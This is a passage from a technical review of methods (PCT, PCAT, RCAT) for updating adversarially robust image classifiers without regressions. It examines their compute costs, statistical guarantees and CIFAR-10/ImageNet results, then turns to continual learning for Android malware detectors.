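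### Computation and access

The loss in line 5 requires three forward passes (computations of a network's output), one through each model. The attack requires more, and the total depends on which loss it uses. A backward pass computes a gradient. For each training example and epoch, the one-step attack leads to these counts:

| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 2 | 2 |
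| RCAT, attack on the classification loss | 4 | 2 |
| RCAT, attack on the whole loss | 6 | 4 |

In distillation on clean images, a developer can compute the old model's outputs once and store them. RCAT can't do this because the adversarial examples change as the new model learns, so both other models have to stay in memory throughout training. Angioni and colleagues used two graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each, but still had to cut the batch size from 128 to 64 images for the last of their ImageNet models. After training, the operator runs only the new model, so RCAT adds no computation to each prediction.

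Training starts from the source model's parameters, so the developer needs access to them. The old model's logits are enough if the attack uses the classification loss, but an attack on the whole loss also needs gradients through the old model. A service that returns only the predicted class would not be enough in either case. The old and source models can have different architectures, but logit matching as written requires them to have the same classes.

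RCAT also needs labelled training data, but not necessarily the data used to train the original models. For ImageNet, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned on 36,000 validation images instead of the much larger training set.

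## The statistical guarantee for training with a non-regression constraint

RCAT penalises the new model for departing from the old one on training examples, which doesn't by itself limit new mistakes on other inputs. Angioni and colleagues prove such a limit for a related problem, where the cap on new mistakes is an explicit constraint, and then argue that the limit also applies to PCT, PCAT and RCAT. The proof for the constrained problem is short and holds under its assumptions, but the argument for extending it to the three training methods is much weaker.

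### The constrained problem

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, had already put updates of text classifiers in this form. They minimised the training loss on condition that the negative flip rate was zero, then relaxed the condition to a rate below some constant. Angioni and colleagues cap the error on the old model's successes instead:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in F}\ \hat L(f, D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat L(f, D_0)\le\hat\epsilon.$$

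$D$ is the training set of $n$ examples, $D_0$ contains the $n_0$ examples that the old model handles correctly, and $\hat L$ is the average loss. $F$ is the set of models that training can choose from. In this section, $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error on the old model's successes, not the perturbation budget.

The ideal solution $f^*$ minimises the true error $L(f,Z)$ subject to $L(f,Z_0)\le\epsilon$, where $Z$ is the whole population of inputs and $Z_0$ is the part that the old model handles correctly.

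The loss determines which kind of flip the constraint limits. With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits negative flips. With the robust zero-one loss, which is 1 if the model misclassifies any point in $B(x)$, $D_0$ contains the examples on which the old model is right everywhere in $B(x)$, and the constraint limits robustness negative flips. In both cases the tolerance is a share of the old model's successes. If the old model is robust on 58.45% of images, as C3 was, a tolerance of 5% allows an RNF rate of up to 2.9% of all images.

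A tolerance of zero would allow no flips. If $F$ contains the old model, at least one model meets this constraint, because the old model makes no mistakes on $Z_0$. A new architecture that can't reproduce the old model may have no solution that meets it.

### The proof

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the right answer as the data grow. Here that means that $\hat f$ eventually does about as well as $f^*$. For a single model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers is enough, since its error on $n$ random examples approaches its true error. But training picks a model after seeing the examples, and favours models that happen to do well on them. The proof therefore assumes a bound that covers every model in $F$ at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

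$$\max_{f\in F}\big|\hat L(f,D)-L(f,Z)\big|\le B(\delta,n,F),$$

where $B(\delta,n,F)$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. (It has nothing to do with the box $B(x)$.) Writing $B_n$ for this bound and $B_{n_0}$ for the same bound on $D_0$, the proof goes as follows:

1. Set the training tolerance to $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon+B_{n_0}$. Every model's error on $D_0$ is within $B_{n_0}$ of its true error on $Z_0$, so any model that truly meets the tolerance $\epsilon$ also meets the relaxed one. The true feasible set therefore lies inside the empirical one, and $f^*$ is among the models that training may choose.
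2. Split the excess error into three differences:

$$L(\hat f,Z)-L(f^*,Z)=\big[L(\hat f,Z)-\hat L(\hat f,D)\big]+\big[\hat L(\hat f,D)-\hat L(f^*,D)\big]+\big[\hat L(f^*,D)-L(f^*,Z)\big].$$

The first and last are at most $B_n$ each. The middle one is at most zero, because $\hat f$ has the lowest training error of all the allowed models. The excess error is therefore at most $2B_n$.
3. The error of $\hat f$ on $D_0$ is at most $\epsilon+B_{n_0}$, and its true error on $Z_0$ is at most $B_{n_0}$ higher, so the true error is at most $\epsilon+2B_{n_0}$.

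The relaxation in step 1 matters. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, construct a problem with two candidate models whose true losses are 1/16 and 1/8. Both satisfy the true constraints, but the better one has no room to spare. In almost every sample, random noise pushes it slightly over one limit or another, so the learner rejects it however many examples it has. (A tolerance of zero is an exception, since a model with no true regressions has none in the sample either.)

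The theorem compares $\hat f$ with $f^*$, the best model that meets the tolerance. $f^*$ may be less accurate than the best unconstrained model, and the theorem doesn't bound the difference. But if $F$ contains the old model, $f^*$ is at least as accurate as the old model.

Zero flips in a sample also do not imply zero flips on other data. Zhang calibrated a rule for when a vision-language model should decline to answer, choosing a threshold that lost no correct answers on the calibration questions. On 5,626 answerable test questions, the rule lost 2 correct answers with one base model and 4 with another.

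### How large the bound is

Chamon and colleagues give a standard formula for the uniform bound, which for the zero-one loss is

$$B_n=\sqrt{\frac1n\left[1+\ln\frac{4(2n)^{d}}{\delta}\right]}.$$

The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible a set of models is. It is the largest number of examples on which the models can produce every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. The table uses $\delta=0.05$ and $d=10$, which is roughly the VC dimension of a linear classifier with nine inputs. In the first row, the old model classifies 85% of the examples correctly, like C3 on clean images. In the other rows, it classifies 58.5% correctly, like C3 under attack.

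| $n$ | $n_0$ | Excess error, at most ($2B_n$) | Regression above $\epsilon$, at most ($2B_{n_0}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 34,000 | 10.9 points | 11.7 points |
| 40,000 | 23,400 | 10.9 points | 13.9 points |
| 160,000 | 93,600 | 5.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 640,000 | 374,400 | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |

Four times as much data nearly halves both bounds. The regression bound depends on $n_0$, so it is looser when the old model succeeded on fewer examples.

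Even for this tiny model class, the 40,000 examples that Angioni and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 leave a slack of 13.9 points, which is more than the 10.8% of C3's defended images that broke when C5 replaced C3 without any treatment. A two-class linear classifier on all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has $d=3{,}073$, which puts $B_n$ at 93 points, and the formula gives no useful number for deep networks.

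The problem is worse for robust accuracy. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018), which Angioni and colleagues cite for the robust case, proves that the Rademacher complexity of two-class linear classifiers is never smaller under attack. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it also usually grows with the input dimension. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a network learned to resist attacks on its entire CIFAR-10 training set but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Any uniform bound that covers that network at that sample size must allow a gap of about 50 points or more between training and test accuracy under attack.

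Learnability of $F$ in the ordinary sense doesn't in general imply learnability under attack, although Angioni and colleagues state that it does. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that contains a perfectly robust model, yet no method that returns a model from the class can learn robustness. The construction uses models that agree on the original inputs, but each model mislabels its own hidden points nearby. Every pattern of vulnerable inputs occurs in some model, so robustness on the training examples doesn't carry over to new ones. Angioni and colleagues' theorem still holds if one directly assumes the uniform bound for the robust loss.

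The guarantee also concerns the model with the lowest training loss, which may not be the one a developer wants. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that robust test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.2 percentage points higher at the end of training than at its lowest.

### Dependence on the old model

The proof treats $D_0$ as a random sample from $Z_0$, which requires the training data and the model class to be independent of the old model. Angioni and colleagues state this assumption and say that more advanced tools could remove it.

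In practice, developers often train both versions on the same data. If the old model were the network with 47% robust test accuracy, $D_0$ would contain nearly all the training images, including many on which the old model would have failed had it not trained on them. Error on $D_0$ would then be a poor measure of error on the inputs where robustness could be lost. The CIFAR-10 experiments have this problem to some degree, because the published classifiers were trained on the same training set. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's validation images comes closer to independence, but anyone who reuses those images for a series of updates loses that independence from the second update on.

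### From constraint to penalty

A flip rate is hard to train on because it changes in jumps, which leaves no useful gradient, and because flips are sparse. Xie and colleagues therefore replaced it with the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions, which they added to the loss with a fixed weight. This made the cap a constant in the loss, so it no longer affected which model minimized the loss. When they retrained the language model BERT-base, the average negative flip rate over seven tasks fell from 4.31% to 2.99%, but it rose on two of the tasks.

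Angioni and colleagues likewise replace the constrained problem with

$$\min_{f\in F}\ \hat L(f,D)+\mu\,\hat L(f,D_0),\qquad \mu\ge 0,$$

and fit the three methods to it:

| Method | Loss on all of $D$ | Loss on $D_0$ | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | classification loss and distance to the old model | distance to the old model | $\lambda\beta$ |
| PCAT | the same, under attack | the same, under attack | $\lambda\beta$ |
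| RCAT | classification loss and distance to the source model, under attack | distance to the old model, under attack | $\beta$ |

They say that the two problems are equivalent. One of the two works they cite for this is Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2015), in *Tikhonov, Ivanov and Morozov regularization for support vector machine learning*, which proves an equivalence for support vector machines, whose training problem is convex. Deep networks don't have this property, and a small example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose training can choose between three models:

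| Model | Error on $D$ | Error on $D_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 10% | 10% |
| Second candidate | 14% | 4% |
| Old model | 15% | 0% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the second candidate is the solution to the constrained problem. The penalised losses, in points, are $10+10\mu$ for the first candidate, $14+4\mu$ for the second and 15 for the old model. The first candidate has the lowest loss when $\mu$ is below 0.5, and the old model has the lowest when $\mu$ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 those two tie at 15, while the second candidate has 16, so no value of $\mu$ selects the second candidate. In a convex problem, a model halfway between the first candidate and the old model would have at most 12.5% error and 5% regression, so it would meet the tolerance with lower error than the second candidate.

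Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same failure occurs in a smooth problem, minimising $\cos x$ with a cap on $\sin x$. They point out that checking whether a real problem is of this kind would require solving the constrained problem first.

Equivalence holds in one direction, because for any $\mu$, an exact minimiser of the penalised loss also solves a constrained problem whose tolerance is the minimiser's own regression. A model with lower error and no more regression would have a lower penalised loss, so none exists. The developer learns this tolerance only after training.

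Very flexible models may narrow the gap. Chamon and colleagues prove that the gap is small, even for some non-convex losses, if the model class can closely approximate every mixture of its members and a few other conditions hold. One condition is that we can splice models within the class of mixtures, using one model on some inputs and another on the rest. In the example, using the first candidate on a random half of the inputs and the old model on the other half gives 12.5% error and 5% regression. But their theorem requires losses that change gradually, which excludes the zero-one loss, and it applies when $\mu$ is optimised rather than fixed in advance.

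Even with the right $\mu$, training may return the wrong model. At $\mu=0.5$, the spliced model ties with the first candidate, which breaks the constraint, so training could return either. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) analyse the general problem in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*. Without convexity, the optimal weights determine only an average of the regressions of several near-optimal models, not the regression of the model that training returns.

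Augmented Lagrangian methods add a further penalty for breaking the constraint. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) adapt them to constrained learning in *AL-CoLe*. In the three-model example, a penalty on regression above 5% affects only the first candidate, so the second candidate wins if the penalty is heavy enough. Rahimi and colleagues note that such methods need careful tuning. Angioni and colleagues do not try them.

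### Logit distance instead of errors

The theorem counts classification errors on $D_0$, but the penalties measure the distance between logits, which can be a poor indicator of those errors. The distance may be large only because the new model is more confident. A change from (0.1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0) is a distance of only 0.01, but it is a negative flip if the first class is correct.

If the old model's correct class leads by $m$, a flip requires a distance of at least $m^2/4$, so small distances rule out flips on confidently classified examples. But a limit on the average distance doesn't translate into a limit on the flip rate. More broadly, Rahimi and colleagues point out that the theory that justifies using substitutes such as cross-entropy for the main objective does not generally extend to constraints.

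PCAT and RCAT have another mismatch besides the looser check of the old model's robustness. Each method searches for one altered input that maximises the whole loss, whereas the penalised form allows a different worst input for each of the two parts of the loss.

In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) match the theorem more closely to training by capping a soft version of churn, the average divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities. They prove that distilling the old model with several distillation weights, then combining the resulting models, comes close to the best accuracy possible under the cap. The proof assumes a convex set of classifiers that includes the old model. The cap discourages corrections of the old model's mistakes as well as new mistakes.

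They also warn against copying the old model only where it agrees with the label, as Milani Fard and colleagues did in a 2016 method. Suppose that 60% of inputs of some kind are cats and 40% are dogs, and that the old model gives exactly these probabilities. A student copies them when the label is "cat" but learns from the label alone when it is "dog". Its average target for "cat" is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so it will predict "dog", although the old model was already as good as possible. The $\beta$ terms in PCT and RCAT are selective in a similar way, but Jiang and colleagues do not analyse those methods.

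### Using the guarantee

The theorem supports the claim that a non-regression constraint need not slow down learning, because both bounds shrink at the usual rate, one with $n$ and the other with $n_0$. The regression bound also applies to models other than $\hat f$. Because the uniform bound covers every model in $F$, the true regression of any such model is at most its measured error on $D_0$ plus $B_{n_0}$, whatever loss or penalty was used to train it. For RCAT, the bound is therefore calculated from how often the trained model fails on $D_0$, not from the value of the distillation term.

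Fresh test data give a much tighter bound because the model is fixed before anyone sees the examples, so the bound need not cover all of $F$. The regression measured on 1,169 new images that the old model defended is within about 4 points of the true value with 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. The uniform bound for the tiny class in the table was 6.9 points, even with 23,400 training images.

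## Experiments on image classifiers

Angioni and colleagues compared PCT, PCAT and RCAT with a naive update. On CIFAR-10, RCAT removed about a third of the negative flips on clean images but hardly any of the robustness negative flips. On ImageNet, it removed about a fifth of each kind. PCT, which trains only on clean images, made most of the models much easier to attack.

### Set-up

Replacing one of the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers with another gives 42 possible updates, 14 of which lower both clean and robust error. Angioni and colleagues left out the four with RNF rates under 3% and tested the other ten. The new model is C5 or C7 in eight of those ten, so the results are not independent. For ImageNet, they ranked five published robust models from I1 (least robust) to I5 (most robust) and replaced each with the next.

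PCT, PCAT and RCAT all start from the better published model and fine-tune it with a learning rate of 0.001.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images for fine-tuning | 40,000 from the training set | 36,000 from the validation set |
| Images for choosing the loss weights | 10,000 from the training set | 9,000 from the validation set |
| Images for testing | 2,000 from the test set | 5,000 from the validation set |
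| Perturbation budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Epochs | 12 | 10 (5 for I5) |

For PCT and PCAT, Angioni and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ at 1 and tried $\beta$ values of 1, 2, 5 and 10. For RCAT, they tried $(\alpha,\beta)$ pairs of (0.75, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6), with the remaining weight on the classification loss. For each method, they picked the setting with the lowest sum of NF and RNF rates on the images set aside for this choice. The sum gives equal weight to a new mistake on a clean image and a loss of robustness.

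### Results of single updates

The table shows four of the 14 updates. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Update | Measure | Naive | PCT | PCAT | RCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 to C5 | Robust error | 40.65 | 84.05 | 47.00 | 40.45 |
| | NF rate | 3.27 | 1.12 | 1.65 | 2.27 |
| | RNF rate | 5.25 | 40.35 | 8.35 | 4.85 |
| C2 to C3 | Robust error | 41.55 | 46.90 | 42.10 | 41.90 |
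| | NF rate | 3.85 | 1.76 | 2.41 | 3.29 |
| | RNF rate | 5.15 | 7.70 | 3.15 | 5.05 |
| C6 to C7 | Robust error | 36.70 | 42.75 | 40.15 | 37.80 |
| | NF rate | 1.35 | 1.06 | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| | RNF rate | 4.00 | 8.25 | 6.95 | 5.00 |
| I1 to I2 | Robust error | 66.98 | 76.54 | 65.38 | 64.78 |
| | NF rate | 2.22 | 2.32 | 2.66 | 1.96 |
| | RNF rate | 2.88 | 7.62 | 2.32 | 2.00 |

RCAT has the lowest sum of the two flip rates in eight of the ten CIFAR-10 updates. PCAT has a lower sum from C2 to C3, and leaving the new model unchanged gives the lowest sum from C6 to C7. On ImageNet, RCAT has the lowest sum in the first two updates. PCAT's sum is slightly lower from I3 to I4 (3.90 against 4.08), and the two methods tie from I4 to I5.

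Angioni and colleagues report these average changes from the naive update, in percentage points. A minus sign is an improvement.

| | NF rate | RNF rate | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT, CIFAR-10 | −1.58 | +11.05 | −4.62 | +15.14 |
| PCT, ImageNet | −0.30 | +14.85 | −3.08 | +22.50 |
| PCAT, CIFAR-10 | −1.12 | +2.16 | −2.59 | +4.38 |
| PCAT, ImageNet | +0.17 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.62 |
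| RCAT, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.18 | −1.62 | +0.29 |
| RCAT, ImageNet | −0.55 | −0.66 | −0.39 | −1.61 |

The reported ImageNet averages do not match the individual results in the same paper. Averaging those results gives RCAT reductions of 0.57 points in the RNF rate and 0.45 in the NF rate, instead of the reported 0.66 and 0.55. The CIFAR-10 averages do match. The discrepancy doesn't change how the methods rank on flips, but the smaller figures are safer to use.

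On CIFAR-10, RCAT reduced the average NF rate from 2.87% to 1.87%, but the average RNF rate only from 4.93% to 4.75%. So about 85% of its improvement in the sum of the two rates comes from clean images, although its purpose is to protect robustness.

### Why PCT destroys robustness

The classification loss and the distillation term in PCT depend on the model's output at $x$ but not at any other point in $B(x)$. The new model can therefore match the old one on every training image and still be much easier to attack.

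The earlier linear example shows how a new model can have zero distillation loss at a point and still lose robustness there. The old model's score was $x_1$, and the attack budget was 0.25. A new model with the score $x_1 + x_2 - 0.1$ matches the old score of 0.3 at the point (0.3, 0.1), so the distillation loss there is zero. But the strongest attack lowers the old score to 0.05 and the new one to −0.2, which changes only the new model's prediction.

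Fine-tuning on clean images also pushes the model in this direction if it favours predictive features that are easy to disturb, as Li and colleagues proposed. The four CIFAR-10 updates that start from C5 fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, C5 had 12.89% clean error and 40.65% robust error.

| Old model | Clean error after PCT | Robust error after PCT |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8.01% | 55.70% |
| C3 | 6.77% | 66.10% |
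| C4 | 6.16% | 72.95% |
| C2 | 5.35% | 84.05% |

The model lost more robustness as it gained clean accuracy. With C2 as the old model, PCT came close to turning C5 into an ordinary classifier. For comparison, *RobustBench* lists a normally trained network of the same architecture with 5.22% clean error and zero robust accuracy. C5 trained with PCT lost robustness on 72% of the images on which C2 had been robust, compared with 9% for the naive update.

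With PCT, robust error on CIFAR-10 rose by only 4 to 6 points in five of the ten updates, including all four that start from C7. Angioni and colleagues' claim that PCT "almost always entirely compromises robustness" is therefore too strong for this dataset.

Other work also finds that distillation on clean images can preserve some robustness. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) reports that a student network trained to copy a robust teacher is more robust than a normally trained one, and that adding adversarial examples to the distillation increases robustness further. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the accuracy under attack of students that saw only clean images depended on how long the teacher had trained, ranging from nearly 40% after 20 epochs to zero after 200.

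Restricting which parts of the network change can also help. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) measures how much each module of a robust network contributes to its robustness, and finds that some contribute little. Fine-tuning only such modules improved accuracy on ordinary images while maintaining robustness. A version of PCT limited to these modules might harm robustness less, but Angioni and colleagues don't include one in their comparison.

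### Why PCAT and RCAT differ

PCAT trains on adversarial examples, yet it raised the RNF rate in nine of the ten CIFAR-10 updates. The four PCAT updates that start from C5 all ended with robust errors between 47.0% and 47.9%, whichever old model they used. This suggests that much of the damage comes from the fine-tuning itself, which replaces the training recipe that made C5 robust with a simpler one. Imitating the old model may also contribute, since PCAT does so even where the old model is wrong.

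RCAT distils the source model (here C5) on every adversarial example and gives the classification loss a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1, compared with 1 in PCAT. Both methods use the same learning rate, so with the plain gradient steps in the published algorithm, the classification loss pulls the model away from its starting point 10 to 20 times less strongly under RCAT. Some of RCAT's advantage may therefore come from changing the model less. Running PCAT with a lower learning rate would test this.

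The one-step attack used in training is probably not the main problem. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning the whole network on Caltech-256 with FGSM left it 10.0 points less robust than fine-tuning with PGD at a budget of 16/255, where the network overfitted to the one-step attack. The gap was smaller at lower budgets, and the updates here use 8/255 and 4/255.

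PCAT's one clear success on CIFAR-10 was the update from C2 to C3, where it cut the RNF rate from 5.15% to 3.15%. However, the robust errors imply that robustness positive flips also fell, from 7.65% to 5.10%, so the new model kept more of the old model's mistakes as well as more of its correct predictions. There was little improvement to lose in this update, because the robust errors of C2 and C3 differ by only 2.5 points.

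PCAT's poor average on ImageNet comes mainly from the update from I2 to I3, where it nearly doubled the rate of robustness negative flips (RNFs). It lowered the rate in the other three updates, and in the last two its rate was lower than RCAT's (1.62% against 1.82%, and 1.92% against 2.06%).

RCAT is least useful when the new model is C7, the most robust of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. It raised the RNF rate by an average of 0.11 points over the four updates to C7, but lowered it by an average of 0.35 over the four updates to C5. In the update from C6 to C7, RCAT raised robust error by 1.10 points and the RNF rate by 1.00, so nearly all the extra failures were on images that C6 had classified correctly under attack. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that constraining flips can increase a model's overall error, and that this may be more evident when the model is very accurate or robust.

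The choice of old model could also matter. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) finds that the robustness a student gains by adversarial distillation varies significantly with the teacher. To address this, it gives more weight to training examples on which attacks transfer between the student and teacher. RCAT's old-model term instead applies only where an attack on the new model fails against the old one. Although RCAT aims to preserve particular successes rather than raise average robustness, this contrast is a reason to try other weightings in it.

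### Four updates in a row

Angioni and colleagues also chained the four ImageNet updates, using each newly trained model as the old model for the next. For every update, they set the weights to $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.4$ for RCAT and $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$ for PCT and PCAT. Each cell gives the NF rate followed by the RNF rate.

| Update | PCT | PCAT | RCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 to I2 | 2.28%, 6.14% | 2.58%, 2.20% | 1.84%, 1.96% |
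| I2 to I3 | 3.16%, 18.32% | 4.76%, 3.98% | 2.30%, 1.58% |
| I3 to I4 | 2.68%, 15.30% | 2.96%, 1.94% | 2.30%, 1.66% |
| I4 to I5 | 2.84%, 27.22% | 3.32%, 3.44% | 2.42%, 2.02% |

RCAT keeps both rates near 2%, about the same as in the single updates. Its final model has 39.22% robust error, compared with 40.64% for the published I5. Each update starts from the next published model and is linked to the previous version only through the old-model term, so damage to the parameters cannot build up across updates.

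Angioni and colleagues compare each version only with its predecessor. They don't report how many of the images I1 defended would be lost by moving straight from I1 to the last version. Each lost image must have flipped in at least one of the four updates, so the loss with RCAT is at most the sum of its RNF rates, which is 7.22% of all images, or 27% of those I1 defended. The real loss is probably smaller, because a later update can restore robustness that an earlier one removed.

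PCT's results make it somewhat unclear which models these rates were measured against. After the second update, the PCT model had 84.08% robust error, so it defended 15.92% of the images. An RNF rate of 15.30% in the third update would mean that the next model failed on 96% of those images while defending 30.28% of all images. Two models with unrelated failures would have more defended images in common. The figures look normal if the reference was instead the published I3, which defended 42.78% of the images. The same applies to the fourth update.

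If so, the table shows flips relative to the published models rather than along the chain, and the bound of 7.22% would not apply. RCAT keeps its models fairly close to the published ones, so its true rates may be similar, but confirming this would require rerunning the comparison.

### Are the gains larger than the noise?

RCAT's average reduction of 0.18 points in the CIFAR-10 RNF rate is fewer than four of the 2,000 test images. The bootstrap standard deviation of a single RNF rate is about 0.5 points, nearly three times as large. This comparison is somewhat unfair to RCAT, because testing two models on the same images cancels part of the sampling error. A paired test would need the results for each image.

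The variation between updates also makes it unclear whether RCAT lowers the RNF rate on average. The change in the rate ranged from a fall of 0.85 points to a rise of 1.00. Treating the ten updates as independent gives a standard error of 0.17 points for the average change, which is about as large as the change itself. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the updates share models and test images. RCAT lowered the rate in seven of the ten updates, but ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 34% of the time.

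The evidence for a reduction in clean negative flips is much stronger. The NF rate fell in all ten updates, by between 0.25 and 1.82 percentage points. These rates also seem to come from the full set of 10,000 test images, because with 2,000 images every rate would be a multiple of 0.05%, and many are not. The clean errors of the seven published models also match the full-set accuracies in *RobustBench* exactly.

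On ImageNet, RCAT lowered the RNF rate in all four updates, by 0.38 to 0.88 points. With 5,000 images and rates this low, the standard deviation of a single rate should be about 0.2 points. The four results share test images, but together they are considerably stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 average.

The way Angioni and colleagues chose the loss weights may have worsened RCAT's results on CIFAR-10. They used 10,000 images from the training set, on which the published models had already trained, so flips on those images are a poor guide to flips on the test set. They also did not include the naive update among the candidates. A developer with images the models had not trained on could include it, and might then leave C7 unchanged when replacing C6.

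### What the old-model term contributes

The experiments don't isolate the part of RCAT that is meant to prevent regressions. They omit a control with plain adversarial fine-tuning, which uses only the classification loss. They also omit a closer control, RCAT with $\beta=0$, which would remove the old model's influence but keep the source model's. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which studies updating models to resist new kinds of attack, does report fine-tuning with and without its added term.

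Without such a control, some of RCAT's gains could come from better overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RCAT lowered average clean error by 13%, and fewer mistakes leave less room for negative flips. The NF rate fell by 35%, more than expected if mistakes disappeared evenly. But fine-tuning may fix the easier images first, which the old model is most likely to get right, and this could also explain the larger drop.

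On ImageNet, PCT, PCAT and RCAT fine-tuned published models on 36,000 validation images. These images were new to the models, which had been trained on ImageNet's training set. The naive update did not use the extra data, which may explain part of why its robust error was 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than RCAT's.

The relative RNF rate corrects for the lower robust error by dividing the RNF rate by the rate expected if the old and new models failed independently. It still fell by 15% to 28% in the four ImageNet updates. The failures of RCAT's models therefore overlap more with those of the old models, which is what the old-model term should achieve. This is encouraging, but fine-tuning might also produce this pattern by fixing cases where the new model only just failed.

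### Evaluation with a single attack

Angioni and colleagues measured robustness only with AutoPGD. Under AutoAttack, two of the ten CIFAR-10 updates fail the condition that the new model should be more robust than the old one. According to *RobustBench*, replacing C4 with C5 lowers robust accuracy from 57.09% to 54.92%, and replacing C2 with C3 lowers it slightly, from 53.51% to 53.42%.

The gap between the two tests also varies between models. AutoAttack's robust error is 2.0 points higher than AutoPGD's for C4 and 6.6 points higher for C1, although part of this difference comes from using all 10,000 test images instead of 2,000. Both gaps are far larger than the 0.18 points in question for RCAT. The fine-tuned models have no published AutoAttack results, so fine-tuning may have improved some models' robustness to AutoPGD more than their robustness to other attacks. Running AutoAttack on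 the old, naive and RCAT models and comparing the results image by image would settle this.

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments. The 2024 version of the paper by Angioni and colleagues ended with the caution that RCAT "does not completely prevent the regression of robustness, but only mitigates it". The published version omits that sentence, but the caution still fits the results. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues later built a method for malware detectors, basing it on PCT instead of RCAT.

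## Malware detectors updated with new data

Malware detectors need frequent updates, partly because attackers change their programs to avoid detection. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of a program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, and rewrite the code until no engine detects it. Malware also changes for ordinary reasons, such as bug fixes, new functions and new compilers (*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, 2026). Researchers call this change in the data concept drift.

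All the results below concern existing malicious and legitimate files. The researchers did not search for modifications that would fool a particular detector, so they measured ordinary negative flips, not robustness negative flips.

Old malware still matters because attackers reuse it. Ghiani and colleagues note that a fairly small number of Android malware families dominate for years, and new variants of them keep appearing. Antivirus products can recognise an exact copy by its signature, a byte pattern taken from the known file, but a slight modification can defeat it. The product then depends on its machine-learning model, which may have regressed.

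### Forgetting and regression

Retraining a detector on all the old and new data at every update becomes impractical as the data grow. The testing institute AV-TEST sees about 450,000 new malware samples a day. Training only on the new data takes less computation but can cause catastrophic forgetting, a collapse in performance on what the network learned earlier. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) credits McCloskey and Cohen with first reporting it in 1989. Continual learning methods are designed to limit forgetting when a model trains on one batch of data after another, with little or no access to earlier batches.

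Forgetting is a fall in average performance on earlier data, so it can hide individual regressions. Ghiani and colleagues illustrate this with two updates tested on ten samples:

| | New mistakes | Corrected mistakes | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 1 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| Update B | 3 | 2 | 1 in 10 |

Both updates cause the same forgetting, but update B has three times as many negative flips. Forgetting is calculated by subtracting gains from losses, as is the change in robust error.

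Forgetting compares the current model with the best earlier version, while the flip rate compares it with the version immediately before it. If the third version of a detector misses a malware sample that the second version detected, and the fourth still misses it, the sample counts as a flip only at the third version but can contribute to forgetting at both.

### Five learning strategies

Ghiani and colleagues tested five continual learning strategies:

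- **Replay** stores a small sample of old data and mixes it into the new training data.
- **A-GEM** (Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory) also stores old examples, but uses them to correct each training step.
- **EWC** (Elastic Weight Consolidation) penalises changes to parameters that were important for earlier data.
- **SI** (Synaptic Intelligence) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates importance during training.
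- **LwF** (Learning without Forgetting) distils the old model's outputs while training on the new data.

A-GEM computes one gradient $g$ on the new data and another, $g_{\text{ref}}$, on stored examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps on the new data would raise the loss on the old. A-GEM then removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

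For example, if $g=(1,-2)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}=(0,1)$, the corrected gradient is $(1,0)$. A small step against it no longer raises the average loss on the stored examples, but it can still raise the loss on some of them.

EWC and SI add a penalty of the form $\lambda\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$, where $\Omega_i$ is the estimated importance of parameter $i$. None of the five strategies gives extra protection to samples that the old model classified correctly, so Ghiani and colleagues added PCT's focal distillation term to each, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$.

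### Flip rates on Android apps

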